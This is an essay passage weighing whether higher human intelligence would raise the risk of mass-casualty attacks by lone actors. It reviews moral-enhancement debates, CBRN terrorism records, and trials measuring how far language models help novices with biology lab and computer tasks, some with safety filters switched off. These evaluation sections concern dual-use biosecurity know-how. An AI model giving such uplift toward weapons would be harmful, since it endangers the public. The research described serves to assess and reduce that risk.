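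*The perfect cognition enhancer*, a post from the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, says that iodised salt comes close to being one. People living inland probably lacked iodine throughout history, so adding it to their salt makes them more intelligent than their ancestors were. The post estimates that ending a deficiency could raise average income by at least 10%, assuming that each IQ point raises it by 1%. Almost nobody objects to this kind of enhancement.

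Nobody proposes removing the iodine to reduce the number of capable terrorists, either. But we would keep it for the children's sake even if we thought removing it would prevent an occasional attack. The double reversal test shows how we judge all the consequences together, and the risk from lone attackers is only one of them.

Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the test's burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

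### The reply from adaptation

The strongest reply is that the present level of intelligence may be special because society has adapted to it. Bostrom and Ord consider a biological version of this argument, that evolution has already given people the best level of intelligence. They answer that evolution favours reproduction over welfare, and that conditions have changed. For example, a larger brain needs more energy, which mattered when food was scarce but matters little now.

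The argument about institutions is harder to dismiss, because people keep adjusting institutions to present conditions. *HIA and X-risk part 2* applies this argument to the control of dangerous technologies. Whatever ability society has to regulate them developed around people as they are now, so a fast change in intelligence in either direction could do harm by disrupting it. Officials might be unable to run the existing safeguards if people suddenly became less intelligent, and the safeguards might no longer contain some people if they suddenly became much more intelligent.

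A commenter in the 2009 debate illustrated this by imagining that everyone became truthful overnight. Honesty is good, but court rules are designed for witnesses who may lie, and a witness who took "the whole truth" literally might never finish testifying. Another participant replied that the period of confusion after a change could still be better than what came before.

Bostrom and Ord treat this kind of disruption as a transition cost. Schools might need new curricula and governments might rewrite their tax codes, but these changes would happen once and the benefits would be permanent. They accept that transition costs are sometimes decisive. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would need new clothes and buildings for little benefit. Greater intelligence would bring much larger benefits, so their answer is persuasive for ordinary disruptions. It fails if a catastrophe during the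 transition could be irreversible, because then the harm would be permanent too.

How serious this is depends on how fast intelligence rises. The rise in Americans' IQ scores took 70 years, which gave schools, courts and police forces time to adjust. Embryo selection would also be slow. A drug or implant that quickly added 30 points would be much more disruptive, especially if only some people had it.

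Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. The test therefore supports small, gradual gains better than the large ones Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

### Reasoning and the decline of violence

None of this shows that smarter people would be less inclined to kill, but the psychologist Steven Pinker offers a reason to think they would be. The main claim of his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* is that many kinds of violence have declined dramatically, including war, genocide, torture and slavery. He thinks better reasoning is part of the explanation. He also presented the book's main claim in a lecture, *A History of Violence* (Pinker, 2011).

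According to a review quoted by Big Think, this part of Pinker's argument begins with the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores that James Flynn found had been going on since testing began. The gains were largest on questions that require abstract reasoning, such as completing a pattern or finding what two things have in common, and much smaller in vocabulary and arithmetic. Pinker argues that abstract reasoning helps people detach themselves from their own point of view and think in universal terms, and that this leads them to better moral commitments, including avoiding violence.

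Pinker called this possible improvement in moral reasoning a "moral Flynn effect" and said only that the idea was "not crazy". Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* goes further and argues that better abstract reasoning has already made people better at moral reasoning. To follow the Golden Rule, for example, a person has to imagine being the victim of their own action.

Reasoning is only one of the causes Pinker proposes for the decline in violence. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he also lists empathy, self-control and a sense of fairness among the faculties that pull people away from violence. In a talk reported by the World Bank, he credited trade, democracy and international institutions with making war less attractive. *Swords into Syllogisms*, published in The New Atlantis, describes his theory as one in which outside forces act on an unchanging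 human nature. If those forces caused most of the decline, raising intelligence without them might achieve little.

The timing is also a problem. Most of the fall in England's murder rate came before 1900, when IQ tests did not yet exist. The National Interest's *Pinker the Prophet* suggests that commerce and state power may have reduced murder unintentionally, and that people began designing arrangements to limit violence only with the Enlightenment. In the United States, the murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980 while IQ scores were rising. Better reasoning could still have helped, but other causes were strong enough to hide any effect it had.

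In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier accepts that violence has declined over the centuries but points out that it still rises and falls from year to year. He therefore thinks we can't use the trend to predict whether next year will be better or worse. The question in his title is more important for judging the risk from lone attackers, who could be gaining access to more powerful weapons even while average behaviour improves.

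The argument that smarter populations would lower the risk from lone attackers depends on two empirical claims. The first is that greater intelligence makes people less likely to commit crimes, including the very few who would otherwise attempt a mass killing. The second is that greater intelligence helps police, analysts and the public detect plots at least as much as it helps plotters conceal them.

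## Positions in between: moral enhancement first, or enhancement for some

Several philosophers think the effect of greater intelligence depends on which other traits change with it and who gets the enhancement first. Persson and Savulescu want people's motives to improve along with their intelligence, and most of the other proposals began as replies to theirs.

### Compulsory if safe

Persson and Savulescu think the danger arises because humans evolved in small groups with simple tools, so their moral instincts suit a world in which nobody could harm distant strangers. In their view, moral education since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has improved people far less than technology has empowered them. They therefore propose moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Their evidence that biology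 shapes these traits includes the tendency of identical twins to resemble each other in them. They also think women are on average more altruistic and less physically aggressive than men, and suggest making men in general more like the men who already resemble women in these respects.

Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that the use of safe moral enhancements "should be obligatory" (quoted in Harris, 2010, *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*). Savulescu defended compulsion in a public exchange with Harris in Belgrade, published as *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015). He argued that governments make children go to school because education is clearly good for them and for society, and that a safe and effective moral enhancement would be no different. Harris agreed that there might be good reasons to compel people to use such an enhancement, but he doubted that anyone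 had found one.

Persson and Savulescu don't claim to have an effective method of moral enhancement. In 2008 they thought biomedical treatment could improve moral dispositions only to a very small extent, and in 2011 they admitted that finding something better might take "quite possibly too much time".

### The cost of waiting

Besides objecting that moral enhancement needs faster science, Fenton disputes Persson and Savulescu's comparison of scientific progress to a lottery with a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything. They thought it would be "almost crazy" to enter such a lottery. Fenton answers that the gain looks small only to people whose lives already go well. Someone who faces disease, disability or crop failure could gain a great deal. She adds that refusing enhancement could also be fatal. If climate change threatens human survival, for example, more capable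 scientists and politicians might find a solution that would otherwise come too late.

Harris argues that while the world waits for moral enhancement, premature deaths that faster science could have prevented will mount up. He also thinks the wait might never end. Persson and Savulescu wrote that moral enhancement would have to reach everyone to eliminate the risk, but they claimed only that it could reduce malevolence, so by that standard no moral enhancement would ever be good enough.

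Persson and Savulescu reply by proposing to pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the research that cognitive enhancement speeds up going into moral enhancement. This removes most of the disagreement about delay, but it doesn't ensure that moral enhancement arrives in time. Companies already sell embryo selection for predicted IQ, while moral bioenhancement is still a proposal.

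### Whether better thinking makes better people

Harris believes that education and better reasoning are the only moral enhancements that have been shown to work. His main example is racism, which he thinks usually rests on false beliefs and careless generalisation. Evidence and logic can correct both, and he credits education, public disapproval and the law with reducing racism dramatically over the past century. The philosopher Tom Douglas had suggested directly weakening emotions such as racial aversion and the impulse to violence. Harris doubts that any drug could do this without also weakening the aversion people ought to feel towards a torturer.

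Persson and Savulescu accept that better reasoning helps against racism. But they point out that people often know what is right and fail to do it, as Harris concedes, and that more knowledge won't give them the motive they lack. They suspect that much apparent tolerance hides a hostility that can return when resources run short, and cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s.

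Both sides could be right about different attackers. Better reasoning might stop someone who plans to kill because of a conspiracy theory, but it does little to stop someone whose wish to kill doesn't depend on a false belief.

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that the two kinds of enhancement can't be cleanly separated. In their view, cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which involves more than knowing a lot of facts. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer make everyday decisions or keep up his friendships. He knows more than most people but lacks wisdom. Most writers on wisdom hold that a wise person cannot be wicked, so an enhancement that made people wiser would also make them morally better.

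Carter and Gordon also argue in the other direction, that morality depends on emotions and emotions involve thought. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that being angry with someone consists of judging that they have wronged you. If she is right, making people's anger fairer means improving their judgement.

The argument about wisdom doesn't remove the danger, because it depends on a broad definition of cognitive enhancement. Embryo selection uses scores that predict results on tests that don't measure wisdom. A drug that improved a poisoner's memory would help the poisoner whether or not philosophers called it cognitive enhancement.

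Carter and Gordon's advice doesn't depend on the definition. They suggest dropping the two labels and asking what each enhancement would do, including whether people would treat each other better and whether someone would be more likely to create or use destructive technology. The example of Ritalin supports this approach. In Belgrade, Savulescu offered it as a moral enhancer because it helps children with attention deficit disorder control their impulses, while Harris valued it more as a cognitive enhancer because it helps them learn. Better self-control would probably prevent some impulsive violence, but it could also help an attacker carry out a long plan.

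### Researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend Harris's complaint about delay. If moral enhancement needs scientific advances, then holding back cognitive enhancement also holds back moral enhancement. They propose a way out in two stages:

1. Regulators allow new cognitive enhancements only for researchers who are trying to develop safe and effective moral enhancement.
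2. Once those researchers succeed, anyone may have the moral enhancement and nobody has to. Cognitive enhancement becomes available too, but only to people who have already taken the moral one.

One of the researchers could be malicious. Gordon and Ragonese reply that the group would be small and that psychological profiling could exclude people who want mass destruction. If one person in a million had such a wish, and researchers were no different from anyone else, a group of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. But scientists have skills and access that most people lack, so screening would have to work very well to justify much confidence. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

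The enhancement might also leak to the public. Gordon and Ragonese accept this risk because they think going without moral enhancement would be more dangerous, though they don't estimate either risk. Leaks seem likely for anything that comes as a pill, since students already take stimulants prescribed to other people.

The second stage deals fairly well with people who refuse moral enhancement, since they would remain unenhanced. But it does nothing about faster science, which could also help unenhanced attackers.

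### Restricted or open access

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons to expect schemes like this to fail. He argues that anyone with an effective method has a strong moral duty to share it, though not necessarily at once. He also expects that withholding it would cause so much justified conflict that selecting recipients with much care would be impractical. He thinks both reasons are especially strong for reproductive genetics, because parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease. Society therefore has a legitimate interest in equal access once the expensive early stages are over.

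Whether enhancement can be restricted depends on the method. A government could license a brain implant that only a few hospitals were able to fit. Embryo selection is harder to control, because clinics already test embryos for other reasons and couples can travel abroad. An entry requirement would also be hard to apply, because parents would have to accept moral enhancement on the embryo's behalf and nobody could judge the child's motives for many years.

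The objection from justice is stronger against a permanent restriction than against a short trial among researchers. Price already limits access to embryo selection, but it doesn't screen out dangerous people. A narrower restriction might achieve more. In the Belgrade debate, Savulescu suggested limiting the most dangerous research findings, such as how to make bird flu more contagious, to people with security clearance. This would still leave everyone free to become more intelligent.

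### People who would refuse

Voluntary moral enhancement has a weakness as protection against lone attackers. The Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good* notes that someone who plans to start an apocalyptic war is unlikely to volunteer. A member of the Belgrade audience made the same point and asked how moral enhancement could work unless it was universal and compulsory. Savulescu answered that it would never be universal and that "all you'll ever be able to do is change probabilities". He gave the example of political leaders, whose decisions about war affect millions of people.

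That answer is reasonable for wars but weaker for lone attackers. Suppose an attacker needs an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 5 IQ points, the number of people above that level would nearly triple. Moral enhancement would then have to make about 65% of willing attackers unwilling just to keep the number of people both able and willing to attack where it was. If half of the willing attackers refused treatment, even a perfect drug would leave that number about 40% higher than before the gain. After a 15-point gain, moral enhancement would have to make 94% of them unwilling.

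Making the drug compulsory would reach more people, but someone who can hide a plot can probably also avoid taking a pill. Nobody could evade the "God machine", Savulescu's most extreme thought experiment. This imaginary computer reads everyone's mind and changes any intention to murder without the person noticing. Savulescu thinks the freedom to commit terrorism isn't worth protecting. Harris replies that nobody could tell how often such a machine had intervened, or trust it to give up its power. Harris also says that adults would join voluntarily in Savulescu's version, in which case the machine would miss the same people as a voluntary drug.

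Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, reject any compulsory moral enhancement. They regard the loss of freedom as a partial destruction of humanity and fear that a state with the power to correct people's motives would become repressive. They recommend voluntary enhancement that encourages long-term thinking and respect for liberty, as an alternative to both extinction and totalitarian surveillance. But someone running an illegal basement laboratory, one of their own examples, is unlikely to volunteer. Voluntary enhancement might still help indirectly if it made neighbours and colleagues more willing to report what they saw.

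### Attackers who think they are doing good

Even people who accepted treatment might remain dangerous. Hardcastle (2018), in *Lone Wolf Terrorists and the Impotence of Moral Enhancement*, argues from research on self-radicalised terrorists that philosophers have oversimplified what leads people to violence. Stronger reasoning or motivation makes people act better only if they agree about what is good and can recognise it and act on it. One of her cases is Christopher Cornell, a young man from the Cincinnati area who described himself as "just a kid who suffered from problems". He pleaded guilty to plotting an attack on the US Capitol and received a 30-year sentence.

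More empathy might not have stopped lone attackers. Hardcastle observes that they often care deeply about the suffering of a community they have adopted, and want to right what they see as a great injustice to it. Such people already have the traits that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen.

Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that moral bioenhancement could make some malicious agents considerably more dangerous and others less so. For instance, a stronger sense of justice might drive a resentful person to take revenge, while more empathy might restrain someone who had never thought about the victims. Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. But a compulsory programme would include the people it made more dangerous, so its effect would depend on how common each type of attacker is.

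Persson and Savulescu could answer that these attackers' sympathy is too narrow. By altruism they mean concern for other people in general, and they think a proper sense of justice keeps anger in proportion and away from people who don't deserve it. This is a good description of what moral enhancement should do, but a treatment would have to widen people's concern as well as strengthen it.

### What drugs have done so far

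No known drug reliably makes people more moral. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, was once the leading candidate. Persson and Savulescu, in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, cited it as a drug that affects altruism and the sense of justice. In a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, men could entrust money to a stranger who might keep it. Of the 29 who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. When Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people in 2020, they found no overall effect on trust. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that oxytocin made men favour their own group, a form of altruism unsuited to preventing terrorism.

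Other drugs have shown effects in the laboratory. In 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, or a placebo. Propranolol reduced unconscious racial bias on a test of reaction times but didn't change people's reported attitudes. In 2015, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that volunteers on a placebo would give up about 44 pence to spare a stranger an electric shock, while those on the antidepressant citalopram would give up about 73 pence. Both studies tested single doses, so they don't show whether the effects would last or change how people behave in daily life.

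The best evidence about real behaviour concerns drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), most often methylphenidate. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues followed more than 25,000 Swedish patients and reported in 2012 that men's crime rate was 32% lower during periods when they took medication. Comparing the same patients on and off medication rules out many alternative explanations, but this wasn't a randomised trial. It also covered ordinary crime among people with ADHD, so it is weak evidence about ideological killers or healthy adults.

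Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects to calling any such effect moral enhancement, because doing so assumes a disputed account of what acting morally is. He argues that alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can also make people more moral by the same standard.

Nobody has tested whether any drug prevents mass killing, and an ordinary trial would be too small to show whether one does. If one person in a million is willing to attack, a trial with 10,000 participants would have about a 1% chance of including such a person.

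## Whether lack of skill is what holds attackers back

People who worry about abler attackers assume that lack of ability stops some would-be mass killers. Evidence on this comes from the record of people who have tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and from trials in which researchers gave beginners an AI model and measured what they could then do in a laboratory. These trials are the closest thing to an experiment in giving people extra ability.

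### Attempts since 1990

The main public record is POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors), a database kept by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers failed and abandoned plots as well as attacks. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) counts 517 incidents between 1990 and 2016. Of these, 400 involved chemical agents, 107 biological agents, 55 radiological material and 18 nuclear weapons or material, with some involving more than one type.

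Ackerman and Jacome concluded that no terrorist or other non-state actor had ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction. They count an attack only if it does more harm than all but the largest conventional attacks. The deadliest doubtful case is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. The company blamed sabotage, but most investigators blamed negligence.

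By June 2024 START's records had grown to 593 incidents, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks, according to Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*. At least 65 of the 284 killed someone. Together they are known to have killed 546 people over 35 years, a little more than three times as many as McVeigh killed in Oklahoma City with one conventional bomb. The true number is probably higher, because public sources give no death toll for 28 attacks. Biological agents are rare in these attacks, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that can't spread from person to person. At least 43% of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency, so many of the perpetrators resembled an army more than a lone actor.

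In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) found that plots by lone actors and small cells had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal organisations. Pinson said in a talk on this research that such actors hardly behave like "the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". Even so, 51% of incidents involving lone actors and small cells between 1990 and 2011 ended in an attack, against 42% for organisations, according to START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*.

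That doesn't mean lone actors are more competent. Ackerman and Pinson found that they largely fit their ambitions to their abilities, and a modest plan is easier to finish. The comparison also depends on the counting method. In figures on chemical weapons from the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), 14 of 56 individuals and cells went on to use an agent, compared with 28 of 78 organisations. But if lone actors choose plans they can manage, abler ones might choose bigger plans, which is a reason to take the fear of abler attackers seriously.

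Binder reports that recorded perpetrators generally lack significant experience with chemical or biological materials. START's data cover 541 perpetrators since 1932 but include the education of only 148. Of those, 105 had at least some university education, though reporters may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one.

These 541 people include criminals with no ideology. Twelve perpetrators who acted alone each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and Binder knows of only one who had an advanced education. The National Academies report that most people who plotted to use a chemical weapon obtained an agent and made some sort of weapon. Killing ten or twenty people with poison evidently takes no special talent, so if attackers lack an ability, it is the ability to kill hundreds or thousands.

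Difficulty may divert some plotters to other methods. START identified 32 cases in which the perpetrators abandoned a CBRN plot, and in 12 of them the perpetrators went on to plan a conventional attack. Some may have given up because the work was too hard, and others because a bomb or a knife suited them better.

Two explanations fit this record. People who want to carry out a huge attack may lack the skill, in which case extra ability would make them more dangerous. Or people who have the skill may almost never want to use it this way, in which case extra ability would matter only if it went to someone who did. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to look at skilled people who tried.

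### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that wanted to start an apocalyptic war. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to violence after the cult failed to win seats in parliament. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

Aum Shinrikyo had more resources than almost any other terrorist group. US Senate investigators estimated in 1995 that it had tens of thousands of followers and over a billion dollars. It recruited science graduates, including a former doctoral student from Kyoto University who led its biological work and a chemist with a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba. It had its own land and buildings, and the police hesitated for years to investigate it because it was a registered religion.

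Aum Shinrikyo attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and all of them failed. Its chemists had more success. They made a nerve agent that killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 12 or 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, depending on the count. About 5,500 people went to hospitals and clinics after the Tokyo attack, but doctors classed some 4,400 of them as "worried well" and sent them home. The attack fell far short of the world war that the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, had wanted.

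Lack of skill explains part of this. Better biologists might have succeeded where Aum's failed, and the cult needed trained chemists for the attacks it did carry out. But Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former senior members in prison, reported in 2011 that Aum's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund its weapons programmes but then distorted them. Aum's leaders also rushed the Tokyo attack because they expected a police raid within days. More intelligent scientists might have solved some of the technical problems, but they seem less likely to have corrected a leader who believed in earthquake machines and whose followers were afraid to contradict him.

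### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the opposite case, if the FBI was right about who sent them. Someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, was responsible and had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, so some doubt remains.

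The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with a billion dollars, had earlier tried to kill people with anthrax and failed. Ivins had worked with anthrax for many years, and he had an equipped laboratory, official permission to handle the material, and a job that explained his presence there. A higher IQ would not give anyone else these advantages.

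Intelligence helps people get jobs in high-security laboratories, but the number of those jobs depends mainly on budgets. Raising everyone's intelligence would therefore change who holds them more than how many people do. The number of insiders would grow only if faster science led governments and companies to open more such laboratories. In Binder's data, sophisticated biological cases are extremely rare and have involved only criminals with inside access.

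The death toll is a poor measure of what Ivins could have done. Ackerman and Jacome describe the material as sophisticated but its delivery by letter as crude, and some of the letters told recipients to take an antibiotic. The sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

### Practice, materials, time and secrecy

Ivins differed from Aum's biologists partly in his tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and can't fully write down. Laboratory workers learn, for example, to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even state weapons programmes had struggled because such knowledge passes between people who work together and is easily lost when they part.

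Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the US biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that others overstate how much lack of skill holds attackers back. They argue that some forms of misuse would need only basic laboratory skills, so a beginner's inexperience is weak protection. Both positions can be partly right, because the skill attackers need depends on the size of the disaster they want to cause. In either case, an intelligent person would probably learn faster but would still need somewhere to practise.

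Getting materials is a separate obstacle from lack of skill. Fissile material is the clearest case. Ackerman and Jacome report that no terrorist organisation known at the time could realistically have made it. A clever person might find a gap in the controls on a dangerous material, but where the controls are good, being clever is not enough to get it.

Time and secrecy matter too. Ackerman and Jacome describe impressive engineering by non-state groups. The Provisional IRA built its own mortars, and the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, built submarines in the jungle. Ackerman and Jacome attribute such successes to a willingness to spend heavily for a long time, technical expertise, a safe place to work and a culture of learning from mistakes. Lone actors seldom have all of these. They usually have to earn a living, and they have no colleagues to notice their errors.

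A lone actor who seeks help risks being reported by a helper. This happened to RISE, a tiny American group that aimed to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members. Seth Carus recounts in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* that two recruits informed on the group, and Chicago police arrested its student leaders in 1972.

Skill still matters when there are other obstacles. Suppose a plotter has one chance in ten of solving the technical problems, one in ten of getting the materials and one in ten of staying hidden for long enough. If these chances are independent, one plot in 1,000 succeeds. If greater skill doubled the first chance, it would double the number of successful plots, even if the other two chances stayed the same. Removing the technical obstacle altogether would multiply successes by ten and no more. Extra skill is useless only when another obstacle is absolute,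 as when the plotter has no way to get fissile material.

Intelligence might also help a plotter avoid detection or find materials, as well as solve technical problems. But each obstacle that depends on access, money or other people's silence reduces how much a plotter gains from being cleverer.

### Could terrorists destroy humanity?

The obstacles are greatest for anyone who wants to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman define "existential terrorism" as actions that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Like Persson and Savulescu, they expect a few people to want this, and they identify several groups that have. In the past, however, these groups' ambitions have far exceeded their capabilities.

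Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons with which terrorists could plausibly threaten humanity by their own efforts. Terrorists who acquired a nuclear bomb could destroy part of a city, but they could not plausibly acquire enough bombs to threaten human survival. Experts disagree about whether biological weapons will remain technically difficult to make. Some expect the obstacles to persist, while others think new tools are steadily reducing the education and experience the work requires, a process known as deskilling. Kallenborn and Ackerman also point to natural limits on how far a disease can spread and to people's ability to respond.

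They conclude that the chance of terrorists causing existential harm is extremely low in the near to medium term, though not zero. One reason is that causing such harm would be much harder for one person than for a group, and every member of a group would have to share the same extreme wish. Greater intelligence could weaken this protection if it allowed one person to do the work of several.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two other routes that need less skill. A terrorist could sabotage humanity's defence against some other danger, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, but this would work only if an asteroid were coming. An ordinary attack could also have terrible side effects, for example if a frightened government banned research that the world later needed to stop a pandemic, but this depends on how governments react. Plans that need less skill tend to depend more on luck, so higher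 intelligence would add most to the danger of a direct attack, which is currently beyond anyone's known abilities.

These conclusions are expert judgements. No attempt has come close enough to success to show exactly which ability was missing.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Trials of AI assistance can test the importance of skill more directly. They measure uplift, which is how much an aid raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluator METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

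*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could spend up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher.

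The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Almost nobody did, far fewer than anyone had expected.

| Share completing all three central tasks | Internet only | With language models |
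|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed rates mean that five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large benefit or disadvantage from the models. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

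Hong and colleagues found some signs of a benefit elsewhere. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though the difference could just about be due to chance. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would be a disadvantage, to 2.62 times.

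The trial also provides a little direct evidence about intelligence. Participants had taken a test of nonverbal reasoning, which is common in IQ tests. In the internet group, those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95. If this ratio is for one standard deviation of the score, as is usual, gaining 15 IQ points would raise an average participant's chance of success from 55% to about 71%, which is about the same increase as the language models provided. A gain of 5 points would raise it to about 61%.

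These figures are very uncertain. The same calculation gives a range of 58% to 81% for the 15-point gain, and this was one of several subgroup analyses by Hong and colleagues. It also covers only the easiest of the three central tasks, because too few people completed the other two to analyse. Still, it suggests that reasoning ability helps with hands-on work as well as written tests. The benefit was moderate, and many people without exceptional scores also succeeded.

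The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and nobody had to hide what they were doing. It was harder in other ways, because a real attacker might spend years on a project and could seek advice from other people. GovAI's essay *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effects of AI outside the laboratory.

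A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. One group had an OpenAI model and the other had only the internet. The group with the model did slightly better, but with ten people the difference could easily be due to chance.

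### Why the models helped so little

Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and confidence in the models fell as the trial went on. This fits the view that beginners lacked practice rather than information.

But the models often gave participants incorrect advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Hong and colleagues observed that people with models requested materials for the DNA task sooner than the others, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Participants therefore lacked correct information as well as the know-how that comes from practice. The transcript analysis also found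 that models from 2026 give better advice.

More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells, a skill that Hong and colleagues say people traditionally learn from a mentor. A lack of tacit knowledge evidently holds people back less on some tasks than on others.

### Tests on paper and on screen

Language models help beginners much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using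 the models' full abilities.

Earlier studies of written plans had found much smaller effects. In 2024 Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND found that access to a model made no significant difference to how workable people's attack plans were. That year OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these gains were too small to rule out chance. If the gains are real, GPT-4 helped the more expert group more.

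More recent assessments show larger gains. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported a test in which biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory plans. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though Anthropic's assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

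Laboratory trials have concentrated on beginners, but the users who worry companies may be trained scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used its model Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Research that could help a weapons programme often has a legitimate purpose too, so the cases don't by themselves show that anyone intended an attack. But they suggest that studies of beginners cover only part of the danger.

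In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused disease outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found that AI gave beginners a fivefold uplift in skill.

Suppose a share s of the risk rises in proportion to beginners' skill and the rest stays the same. If a fivefold uplift in that skill doubles the risk, then 5s + (1 − s) = 2, so s is one quarter. On this reading, the forecasters treated about a quarter of the risk as limited by beginners' lack of laboratory skill and the rest as determined by other things. Their forecasts are opinions about an unlikely event, and they cover accidental outbreaks as well as attacks. The forecasters may also have inferred something about experts from a fivefold uplift for beginners. But the estimate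 seems reasonable given the record, in which both skill and access mattered.

### Borrowed expertise and higher intelligence

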